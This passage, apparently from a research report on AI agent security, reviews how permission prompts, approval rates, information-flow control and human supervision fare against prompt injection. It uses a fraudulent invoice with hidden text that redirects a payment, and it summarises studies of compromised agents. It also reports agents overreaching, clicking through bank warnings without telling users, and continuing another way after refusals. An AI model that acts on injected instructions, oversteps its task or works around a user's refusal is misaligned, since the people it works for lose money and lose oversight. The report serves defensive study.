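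The models also answered the same request differently depending on irrelevant details. During a calendar task, they granted a permission in 26 of 32 trials when the calendar app requested it, but in none when a music app made an otherwise identical request. In another test, Qwen refused a calendar pop-up in all ten trials during a music task but allowed it in 13 of 14 during a calendar task.

The researchers used artificial pop-ups and a single agent framework, and newer models may do better. Still, the results suggest a risk for agents that operate a bank's website. If the bank displays "You have not paid this account before. Continue?", the agent may click "Continue" without telling the user. The bank would assume that a person had read its warning. Unless the provider makes the agent pass such questions on to the user, whether the warning works depends on the habits the model learned in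 training.

### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control labels each piece of data so software can distinguish an account number in a stranger's invoice from one the owner typed. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) use this method in FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*.

FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and separately records who may read it. The owner's request is trusted, and an email from outside is normally untrusted. When the model combines the two, the result is untrusted, because the email could have influenced any part of it. Before a consequential action such as a payment, FIDES checks that

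label(choice of tool) ⊔ label(argument 1) ⊔ … ⊔ label(argument *n*) = trusted.

The symbol ⊔ combines labels, and one untrusted item makes the whole combination untrusted. The check therefore blocks a payment to an account number from the fraudulent invoice, however persuasive the hidden text is. It also blocks a payment to the real plumber if the agent took the account number from a genuine invoice.

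In Costa and colleagues' tests, no AgentDojo attack that they judged genuine succeeded with the checks on, compared with 152 against an ordinary agent. But the strict checks also blocked legitimate work. When there was no attack, the ordinary agent completed 98.8% of banking tasks and FIDES completed 52.5%. Many of those tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks forbid. Costa and colleagues used older models, and a stronger one completed more tasks overall, but the checks would still stop a better model from following instructions in an untrusted invoice.

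FIDES can recover some of these tasks by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. It stores the text under a name, which the planning model can use without reading the text itself. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the text and answers questions about it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that CaMeL, another research system, uses the same separation.

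This separation alone does not make the invoice safe to pay. The second model could copy the fraudster's account number into a stored value, and the planning model could pass that value to the payment tool without reading the hidden text. FIDES blocks such a payment only if its policy requires both the decision to pay and the account number to be trusted.

A developer could instead limit what the second model may answer. For example, the model could be allowed only to choose a supplier from the owner's saved list, and the payment tool would then use the account saved for that supplier. Hidden text could then redirect a payment only to another supplier on the list. The invoice would still supply the amount, so the owner would also need a spending limit.

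*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) describes a more recent system that separately checks whether each value in a tool call is supported by the user's request, the audited history of the task or a safe default. If an account number first appeared in text that prompted the action, finding it again later does not count as support, so an agent could not make the fraudster's number acceptable by saving it in a note and reading it back.

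Someone still has to decide which sources to trust and which actions count as consequential. Michael and Roesner observe that CaMeL and FIDES build these decisions into the system, and that users can often label their own request but not outside data or tools. *Optimizing Agent Planning* presents a successor to FIDES that lets users override its default policy, but it has to ask them each time. Otherwise, the provider mostly makes these decisions. A deployer that knows its own suppliers might make them better, for instance by marking its accounting records as trusted and everything in the inbox as untrusted.

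## How often users approve agents' requests, and what that rate shows

An approval prompt protects a user only if the user refuses harmful requests. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve nearly all the requests they see. Harmful requests are probably rare, so the approval rate would be high even if users refused every harmful one. The high rate therefore doesn't show that users have stopped reading the requests.

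### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic reported in its article on how it built auto mode that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August 2026 it gave a newer figure of 97%. Most of the prompts are requests to run a command or change a file during programming work. Anthropic did not publish the number of users or prompts behind either figure, or separate rates for risky and routine actions. The figures don't cover people who let an agent read their mail or pay their bills.

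Many users had already changed their settings to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. About 62% had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. The approval rate doesn't count actions that these settings allowed without a prompt, so it understates how much users allow.

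Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. Its data come from interactive Claude Code sessions by people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and nearly all the work was software engineering.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (about 750 sessions) |
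| Turns the user interrupted | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic thinks experienced users approve fewer individual steps because they watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the interruptions may have had little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic lists five common reasons, and none of them is stopping a dangerous action. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start.

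Watching an agent and interrupting it also works better for programming than for payments. A developer can test the agent's code and undo a bad edit, but an owner who notices a wrong transfer a minute later may already have lost the money.

### Why a high approval rate does not prove carelessness

Suppose a share *b* of all requests is harmful. If users approve a share *h* of the harmless requests and a share *m* of the harmful ones, their overall approval rate is

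*A* = (1 − *b*) × *h* + *b* × *m*.

Only *m* measures how well prompts stop harm, and it barely affects *A* when *b* is small. If two requests in a thousand are harmful (*b* = 0.002), approving all the harmful requests instead of none raises *A* by just 0.2 percentage points. The table shows two imaginary users who each answer 10,000 requests.

| | Careful user | Careless user |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
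| Harmless requests approved | 9,300 of 9,980 | 9,280 of 9,980 |
| Overall approval rate | 93% | 93% |

Unless harmful requests are fairly common, a high approval rate doesn't prove that users approved any. Users who approve 97% of requests refuse 3%, so they must have approved some harmful ones if more than 3% were harmful. The share of harmful requests is probably lower than that. In OpenAI's example, the automated reviewer refused about 1% of the actions it had to review. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of tool calls through its public API were irreversible, and even that includes ordinary emails to customers.

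The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret, because users may have become less careful or newer models may have made fewer requests worth refusing.

Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission requests. These figures show that users do sometimes push back. But a developer can reject a sound plan because they prefer a different design, and has little reason to refuse a routine command that runs tests, so a large gap would be normal even among users who read every plan and request.

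Harmful requests can do a lot of damage even if they are rare. Anthropic says developers may face dozens or hundreds of approval decisions a day. If 0.2% of requests are harmful (*b* = 0.002), a company with 100 developers who each answer 100 prompts a day would see 20 harmful requests daily.

To measure *m* directly, a provider would have to identify the harmful requests without looking at users' answers, then count how many of them users approved. It would need each user's original instructions, since deleting a folder is harmful only if the user wanted to keep it. Records of how long users looked at each prompt, and how each user's answers changed over time, would help show whether they were paying attention.

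Finding 500 harmful requests at *b* = 0.002 would mean searching about 250,000 prompts, which a large provider has. Recognising the harmful ones is harder. Anthropic had only 52 real cases of overreach when it tested auto mode, because an agent first had to attempt something dangerous and someone then had to notice and label it.

### A test with planted dangerous commands

Researchers can plant harmful requests instead of waiting for real ones. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid professional testers did coding tasks with an agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

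The testers therefore approved 86.4% of the harmful requests, which is a direct estimate of *m*. If ordinary users behaved the same way, they would approve about 17 of the 20 harmful requests in the earlier example.

People may be more careful at work than the testers were, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes a laboratory study of browser warnings in which more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode as the default. Still, people would have to be far more careful at work than in the test for the prompts to catch most dangerous commands.

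Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with repetition wearing down attention, but it may also arise because testers who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. So people do approve harmful actions in real work. But the 6.3% is not an estimate of *m*, because the sample included only flagged sessions and Anthropic did not report how many harmful requests users had refused.

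### How developers decide

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they make these decisions. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and used the answers to design a survey, which 115 people completed. Of these, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Most survey respondents (73.0%) said they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of the interviewees described partial or no understanding. Interviewees could follow what they saw, such as changed files and logs, but were less sure how an agent chose its next step or where their data went. In the survey, 62.6% doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed.

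Of the respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Some said they looked mainly at one detail, such as the file name (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%).

What people would allow depended heavily on the type of access and whether it suited the task.

| Request | Most common attitude | Share of respondents |
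|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| Work in an isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| An action that doesn't fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
| Access to sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Access to email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
| Full administrator rights | Would never grant | 56.1% |

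Most of these developers said they would never give an agent access to their email, but anyone who uses a mail assistant has already granted that access. The developers were presumably thinking of coding agents, which seldom need to read email.

Respondents also said they looked more closely at some requests, especially those to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%) and those they did not expect (63.6%). These habits would help if an agent unexpectedly requested permission to delete a folder. They would help less with the fraudulent invoice, because the owner asked the agent to pay the plumber and so expects a payment request.

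Users scrutinized agents less when they trusted them. In the survey, 57.0% of respondents said they were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor, and 31.8% said they supervised an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful with permission requests over time.

Deadlines had a similar effect. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver some work decided "I'm not going to read anything" and tested the result afterwards. Another often approved requests without much thought when in a rush. The survey did not separately measure how time pressure affected permission decisions, but 42.1% said they sometimes skipped the agent's written reasoning because of time, tiredness or too much information.

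Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference. A harness that learned standing rules from past clicks could turn a week of rushed approvals into permanent permissions.

After one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, the agent stopped asking and continued in a different way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected those refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

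In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about seven types of agent action, and 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools, which would include reading a stranger's web page or calling a payment service.

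Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not reliably more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. However, developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were more careful with several risky types of action, including destructive commands.

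Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of these developers, 70% often did so for some type of action, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to review requests less closely, so permission prompts may get the least attention from developers whose agents do the most.

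Both surveys relied on volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour. Research on phones gives a reason to doubt such accounts.

### Android permissions and browser warnings

Early Android phones listed an app's permissions just before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the laboratory group, 42% did not know permissions existed. Only 3% of the online group correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

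Most of the online group said they had rejected an app at least once because of its permissions. When the researchers asked laboratory participants for details of such a rejection, only 20% could give them. The share of people who read requests carefully may likewise be lower than the 47.7% who told Salerno and colleagues that they do.

Browser warnings were more effective. Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome in 2013. The table shows how often people continued to the site despite each kind of warning.

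| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may contain malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Connection may not be secure | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Nearly all warnings of the first two kinds were correct, so *b* in the earlier formula was close to 1 and the overall rate was almost the same as *m*. People heeded most of these warnings, which is good evidence that warnings can work. A warning about an insecure connection was much less informative, because a badly configured website could trigger it without any attack. A high rate for that warning might mean that people ignored real danger or that they correctly recognised false alarms.

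The two browsers' rates differ partly because Firefox remembered users' exceptions and Chrome did not. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who leaves one site after a warning about its connection but visits another nine times despite the warning. Chrome would show this person ten warnings, nine of which they would ignore, for a rate of 90%. Firefox would stop warning them about the second site after the first visit, so they would ignore one warning out of two, for a rate of 50%. An agent's "don't ask again" button distorts approval rates in the same way. If users apply it to harmless commands, their approval rate falls even though they are no more careful than before.

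Google later redesigned Chrome's connection warning. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes the new version, which had simpler text, a bright blue button for returning to safety and a link to continue that appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced". In a field experiment, users heeded 30.9% of the old warnings and 58.3% of the new ones. When the new text appeared in the old design, they heeded 32.1%, so nearly all the improvement came from the buttons and layout.

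After the general release, the share rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, which suggests that novelty was not the main reason for the rise. The design made many people safer, but people still did not understand the danger very well. Given one correct and one wrong consequence of ignoring the warning, only 49.2% picked the correct one, no better than guessing.

### Whether people get used to approving

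Habituation means responding less to something after seeing it many times. Akhawe and Felt found evidence that people paid less attention to warnings if they saw them more often. The falling refusals in Anthropic's test fit the same pattern.

Code review provides a longer record. Developers propose changes to a shared program by submitting a pull request, which somebody else reviews. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of people's reviews.

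Better agents could explain both the rise in approvals and the drop in review comments, because good code needs fewer comments. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality over time, so they could not rule this out. They think habituation is more likely, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. But the same pattern would appear if those reviewers had received the most improved code. Approval of human developers' pull requests fell over the same months, so the reviewers were not just becoming more lenient with everyone.

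A reviewer can sensibly trust an agent to avoid ordinary mistakes because its code has improved, but that improvement is a weaker reason to trust it to resist prompt injection. An agent that has paid 200 invoices correctly may still obey instructions hidden in the next one, and its good record makes the owner less likely to check.

### How agent prompts differ from browser warnings

Most Chrome users saw no more than one connection warning a month, according to Felt and colleagues. An agent can produce more prompts than that in an hour, so a redesigned prompt would probably lose its effect sooner than Chrome's warning did.

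A browser shows a warning because it has detected a problem, but most agent prompts appear because a type of action needs permission. Users can therefore infer almost nothing about the danger from the fact that a prompt appeared. The prompt for a fraudulent invoice might look the same as those for the last 50 genuine ones. An attacker may also be able to influence the text of an approval request.

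Chrome could steer everyone towards leaving the site because that was usually the safer choice, but an agent that steered users towards refusing every request would rarely finish a task. Strong visual cues make more sense for the few requests that the harness flags as suspicious.

For the invoice, the harness could show such a warning only when the account number differs from the one the owner last paid. It could display both numbers and make "Do not pay yet" the prominent button. A small business would probably see only a few of these warnings a year.

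## Experiments that compare ways of asking for permission

An experiment can compare ways of asking for permission by giving everyone the same agent and the same work, and varying only how the agent asks. Approval rates from ordinary use can't show which way protects people best, because people who choose different settings also differ in their tasks and experience. Few such experiments exist, and in most of them the agent went wrong without an attacker.

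### Standing rules, approval prompts and an automated reviewer

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of asking for permission with 113 Americans who had no professional software background. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes, including questions before and after. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

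One group approved or refused every action. In another, an automated reviewer let eight actions run and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The remaining participants began by setting standing rules that told the assistant to go ahead, ask first or never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five necessary actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

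| | Approval of every action | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of all overreach actions that ran | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |
| Share of overreach prompts that participants approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

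Standing rules protected people least. In Yan's adjusted comparison, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer (3.2 to 25.8). The second difference was no longer statistically reliable after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but participants took time to set them, so the total time saved was too small to distinguish from chance. The saving would presumably grow over weeks of use, since people set the rules only once.

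The rules did badly mainly because participants set most of them to "ask", which left the decision to a later prompt. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran under standing rules, participants had approved 133 in a prompt, and 15 ran automatically. Because only 26 rules allowed or blocked actions in advance, the experiment provides little evidence about how well firm rules protect people.

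Both actions involving private information were overreach, so a "never" rule for that category would not have blocked any legitimate action. Only 10 of 35 participants chose it, and 23 chose "ask". They could not have known what would come up that day, and an assistant that may never open private information is not much use to most people. With narrower categories, more participants might have been willing to decide in advance.

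The results for the automated reviewer suggest a different improvement, which is to refuse the actions it flags instead of asking the user about them. The reviewer flagged every case of overreach, but participants then approved 46.1% of them. Refusing all ten flagged actions would have prevented all the overreach, but it would also have blocked three necessary actions: the airport ride, the removal of a promotional email and the deletion of a duplicate itinerary. That is a lot to lose in a test of 18 scripted actions, and a reviewer would miss some overreach in real use. Still, the reviewer's flags were better justified than many of the approvals that overrode them.

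Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how much protection they have.

Yan recruited 19 of the 35 people in the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, to bring the group closer in size to the others. These later recruits don't seem to explain the group's poor result. Among the 94 people who were randomly assigned, standing rules did even worse, blocking 25.0 points less overreach than approval of every action and 19.0 points less than the automated reviewer.

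### Why the 66.8% approval rate is hard to interpret

People with standing rules approved each of the seven overreach actions more often than people in the other groups did.

| Overreach action | Approval of every action | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
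| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |

People with standing rules saw a prompt only for actions they had set to "ask", whereas everyone in the first two groups saw one for all seven actions. The results therefore don't show that setting rules made people approve more. For private messages, the ten participants who chose "never" saw no prompt, and they were probably the most likely to refuse. If those ten had refused and the two who chose "allow" had approved, the approval rate would have been 54.3%, not 73.9%.

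Selection of this kind probably explains only part of the gap. Prompts were missing for 46 overreach actions in the standing-rules group. Even if participants had refused all 46, they would have approved 54.3% of the full set, still more than either of the other groups. With only 35 people, chance could explain some of the remaining gap. People who had just told the assistant to ask first may also have felt they had already dealt with the risk. Yan did not collect participants' reasons and draws no causal conclusion from the approval rates.

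Approving overreach was not always a mistake. "Overreach" here means an action beyond the day's tasks, and a user offered $12 travel insurance may reasonably decide to buy it. Nearly everyone accepted the call to the airport. But some participants approved things they had earlier ruled out. All had answered questions about similar actions before the simulated day began, and those with standing rules later approved 24 of the 56 prompts they saw for overreach of a kind they had said the assistant should never do.

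Most importantly, the experiment did not test prompt injection. The simulated assistant overreached without any planted text, and every permission prompt described the action truthfully. A participant could spot the overreach by comparing the prompt with the day's tasks. That comparison would not expose the fraudulent invoice, since the owner expects to pay the plumber. Some injected actions, such as forwarding a whole inbox to a stranger, would look more alarming than a lounge pass, and people might refuse those more often. The experiment did not measure how often people would refuse either kind of injected action.

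### Predicting what a user would allow

If people won't set their rules in advance, software might be able to infer them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicts whether a user would let an agent share a piece of personal data. This project is separate from the survey of developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues.

The first study involved 205 Americans, two of whom gave invalid responses. Participants imagined they were training a personal assistant. For each request, such as one to share a passport number with a travel-booking tool, they could answer "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never". A quarter of the questions included data the task did not need.

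Participants often shared unneeded data, about 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary and about 38% of the time even when they recognised it wasn't. They were more careful with money, answering "always" to 22.2% of requests in finance, compared with 55.6% in entertainment.

The prediction model combines a language model with collaborative filtering, the technique behind many film recommendations. The language model uses a description of the user, including age range, education and attitude to privacy, and some of the user's past answers. Collaborative filtering finds people who have answered similarly and supplies the answer they would probably give. Wu and colleagues tested the combination on questions they had held back.

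| | All requests | Requests where the model was most confident |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests covered | 100% | 25.9% |
| Predictions that matched the user's answer | 85.1% | 94.4% |

The higher figure therefore leaves about three quarters of requests for the user to decide. In the full test, the model also approved 15.2% of the requests that users had answered with "never".

Wu and colleagues tested the model on 7,563 answers, of which 5,244 allowed the sharing, so a program that always allowed sharing would have been right 69.3% of the time. With no record of a user's past answers, the model was right slightly less often, 66.9% of the time, though unlike that program it would have refused some requests. A few past answers raised its accuracy to 77.7%, so nearly all its advantage came from information about the particular person's choices.

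Accuracy was lowest for some of the data that matters most in a payment. The model predicted every choice about hobbies correctly but only 59.1% of choices about payment details. Most of those errors were refusals of things the user would have allowed, which is safer than allowing things the user would have refused. The study covered only data sharing, and the model had no training on the separate decision of whether to let an agent send money.

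### Whether a predicted choice counts as consent

Wu and colleagues trained and tested the model without any answers that included "ask me next time", which made sense technically because only "always" and "never" are lasting instructions. But those two made up less than half of participants' answers to requests for data the task needed, with an average of 33.8% "always" and 10.7% "never". In the rest, people asked to decide again. The 85.1% therefore measures how well the model reproduces decisions people were willing to make permanently. It doesn't show which decisions they wanted to keep making themselves. Yan's participants chose "ask" for four rules in five, so they wanted to keep making most of these decisions.

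The argument for treating a prediction as consent starts from the user's choice to turn the predictor on. People can let others decide for them, and an employer who tells an assistant "you know what I like, just order lunch" has in some sense agreed to the lunch. Similarly, a user might be said to have agreed to what the predictor allowed if they understood how it worked and could see and reverse its decisions. Wu and colleagues envisage something like this, in which the system refers uncertain cases to the user and lets the user withdraw permissions.

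In that case, however, the user has agreed only to the use of a predictor. A correct prediction that someone would say yes is evidence about that person, but it isn't their permission, just as knowing a regular customer's tastes doesn't entitle a shopkeeper to charge the customer's card. The difference is even clearer with collaborative filtering, which bases part of the prediction on other people's choices. When the model has no past answers from a user, it may grant access based on the user's age and education before the user has decided anything.

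A model trained on past approvals also learns from careless ones, and Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue. Yan's participants approved 24 actions of a kind they had earlier ruled out, so a model trained on their clicks would make different predictions in those cases from one trained on their stated wishes. Neither set of answers is obviously the true one, because people sometimes change their minds for good reasons when they see a particular case.

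Prompt injection makes even a perfect forecast of the user's answer unsafe. Suppose the owner of the small business would approve a £640 payment to Hill Plumbing without checking the account number. A predictor that always matched the owner's decisions would approve it too, and the fraudster would get the money. The owner would have said yes only because the permission prompt didn't show where the account number came from. To protect the owner, the software would have to predict what they would want if they knew that, and their past clicks contain little information about it.

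Predictions are still useful elsewhere. A model could refuse requests that the user would almost certainly refuse, or share the user's taste in music without asking, where a mistake does little harm and the user can correct it. If the predictor approves a payment, recording that would be more honest than recording that the user consented.

### Confirmations placed within a task

Another approach keeps the decision with the user but changes when the agent asks. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared a single check at the end of a task with checks at chosen points along the way.

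The researchers first watched eight people deal with agents' mistakes. Most checked the result, looked back through the steps to find the first wrong one, explained the correction and had the agent redo the work from there. Checking after every step would catch mistakes early but waste time, and checking only at the end can mean redoing everything. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each step right, it completes ten steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time.

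Zhou and colleagues turned this into a formula for the user's expected time. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i* and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is then

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *P*₀ × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*ₘ × (*d*ₘ + *f*ₘ + *r*ₘ + *V*(*m* − 1)),

where the sum runs over the steps *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. Here *c* is the time the check takes, *P*₀ is the probability that all the steps since the last check are right, and *P*ₘ is the probability that the first mistake comes at step *m*. If there is a mistake, the user spends *d*ₘ finding it and *f*ₘ explaining the correction, and the agent spends *r*ₘ redoing the steps. *V* is the shortest expected time from a given point, assuming the best choice of later checks. A program works backwards from the end of the task and picks the checks that make the total smallest.

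In the main experiment, 48 participants supervised simulated agents as they filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Checks along the way cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 participants preferred them. Nearly all the benefit came from tasks with early mistakes, which the checks shortened by about 29%. They shortened tasks by about 2% when the mistake came in the middle and lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late.

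These are good reasons to place checks within long tasks, but the experiment measured time, not how well the checks protect users. Six of each participant's seven trials contained a mistake, so participants had good reason to look for one. A user whose agent meets an injected instruction once in a thousand tasks has much less reason to look. The formula also assumes that the agent can go back and redo a wrong step. The agent can't take back a bank transfer to a fraudster, so the check on a payment has to come before the money is sent, however long that takes.

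In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied harmful steps more directly. They had 48 participants supervise agents on live websites under four different arrangements. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the arrangements built around a plan, but these arrangements did not improve people's ability to stop such actions, once visible, as much. The benefit therefore came mostly from preventing problematic actions, and less from users noticing and stopping them.

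### People supervising a manipulated agent

There is very little evidence on how well people notice that an attacker has redirected an agent. In the closest study, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with compromised agents on realistic tasks. The nine scenarios ranged from choosing a job candidate to managing email. In five, the attacker tampered with what the agent read, for example by hiding a note in a CV. In the others, the attacker tampered with the agent's memory or tools.

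Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, and 2.7% correctly identified it. Beforehand, 75.3% had said they were confident they could spot the risks of AI. Experts sometimes did worse than other people. Li and colleagues think this is because the experts concentrated on how the agent was working and paid less attention to what it produced.

These rates show how rarely people become suspicious on their own, not how often they would refuse an action at an approval prompt. Someone who reads a biased summary of job candidates may have nothing to refuse, and an agent that secretly forwards a message and deletes the evidence leaves little to notice. A clear approval prompt before the message was sent might have helped users catch more of the attacks. No published experiment seems to have measured how often users refuse actions caused by injected instructions, or compared approval of every action,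 standing rules and an automated reviewer on the same attack.

Li and colleagues also examined warnings. Some increased people's trust in the agent, perhaps because a product that displays warnings looks well protected. The more effective warnings interrupted the work and made the facts easy to check. More than 90% of the people who perceived the risk said afterwards that they would be more careful, but a promise made just after the experiment is weak evidence of what they would do a month later.

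Related experiments cover parts of the problem. *Dark patterns* are web designs that trick people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a box that is already ticked. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did some tasks on deceptive websites themselves. For other tasks, they supervised Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, by watching recordings of it, and they could skip the rest of a recording if they disagreed with the agent.

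| Deceptive design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful options selected by default | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Important information hidden | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Unnecessary registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Across the 16 designs, results were better with supervision for ten, the same for four and worse for two. Yet people reported noticing fewer of the tricks when they supervised, because they followed the agent's path and paid less attention to the rest of the page. Many avoided a trick only because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Stopping the agent this way could block an injected action that looked odd, but not a payment that looked routine. Each figure in the table comes from about a dozen people or fewer.

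People also miss hostile text when they browse without an agent. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, put harmful instructions into privacy policies on test websites and asked 39 people to complete ordinary tasks there. All but one (97.4%) agreed to the policies. An owner who opened every page might therefore still miss the planted text. This is a reason to show the account number and its source in the permission prompt instead of expecting the owner to read what the agent read.

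*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested 36 people with a coding agent whose work was sometimes wrong with no visible sign of failure. An earlier round, with 12 people, found that users often did not realise they had stopped supervising properly. If so, telling people to pay more attention will help only a little.

### Which design changes have measured support

Several changes have some experimental support, though for different purposes.

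| Design change | Measured result | What the test involved |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about every action instead of setting broad standing rules | 20.1 points more overreach blocked, with more prompts (Yan) | An agent that overreached by itself |
| Having an automated reviewer choose what to ask about | 10.0 prompts instead of 18.0, with 46.1% of overreach still approved (Yan) | The same agent |
| Predicting choices from past answers | 85.1% of predictions matched (Wu and colleagues) | Imagined requests to share data |
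| Placing checks within a task | 13.54% less time (Zhou and colleagues) | Ordinary mistakes |
| Supervising through a plan | Fewer problematic actions (Chen and colleagues) | Agents on live websites |
| Warnings that interrupt and are easy to check | Better than other warnings (Li and colleagues) | Compromised agents |

Only the warnings are supported by a test with deliberately compromised agents. The first row also calls for caution because it compares 18 prompts with about 11 on a single short day. Someone who had to approve every action for months might soon stop reading most of the prompts.

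Other changes are still proposals. Yan suggests showing users, before they choose "ask", how many prompts the rule is likely to produce. Software could also detect repeated answers and offer a narrower rule for the user to confirm, such as always allowing messages to one colleague but asking about new recipients. For actions that can be undone, a short countdown could give the user time to cancel.

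*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends letting an agent finish a group of related changes and then showing them together for review. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) proposes organising the display around the user's goals and expectations instead of a list of single actions, and adding screenshots or short replays so that users can check how the agent did the work.

The narrower rule looks the most useful of these for the fraudulent invoice, because it could limit automatic payments to the plumber's saved account. A countdown would help little, because the owner might not be watching and the bank might not be able to recall the transfer. Group review would come too late if the payment was part of the group, and a replay of the agent's screen would show a normal-looking invoice with the instructions still hidden.

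## Who bears the loss when a manipulated agent makes a payment

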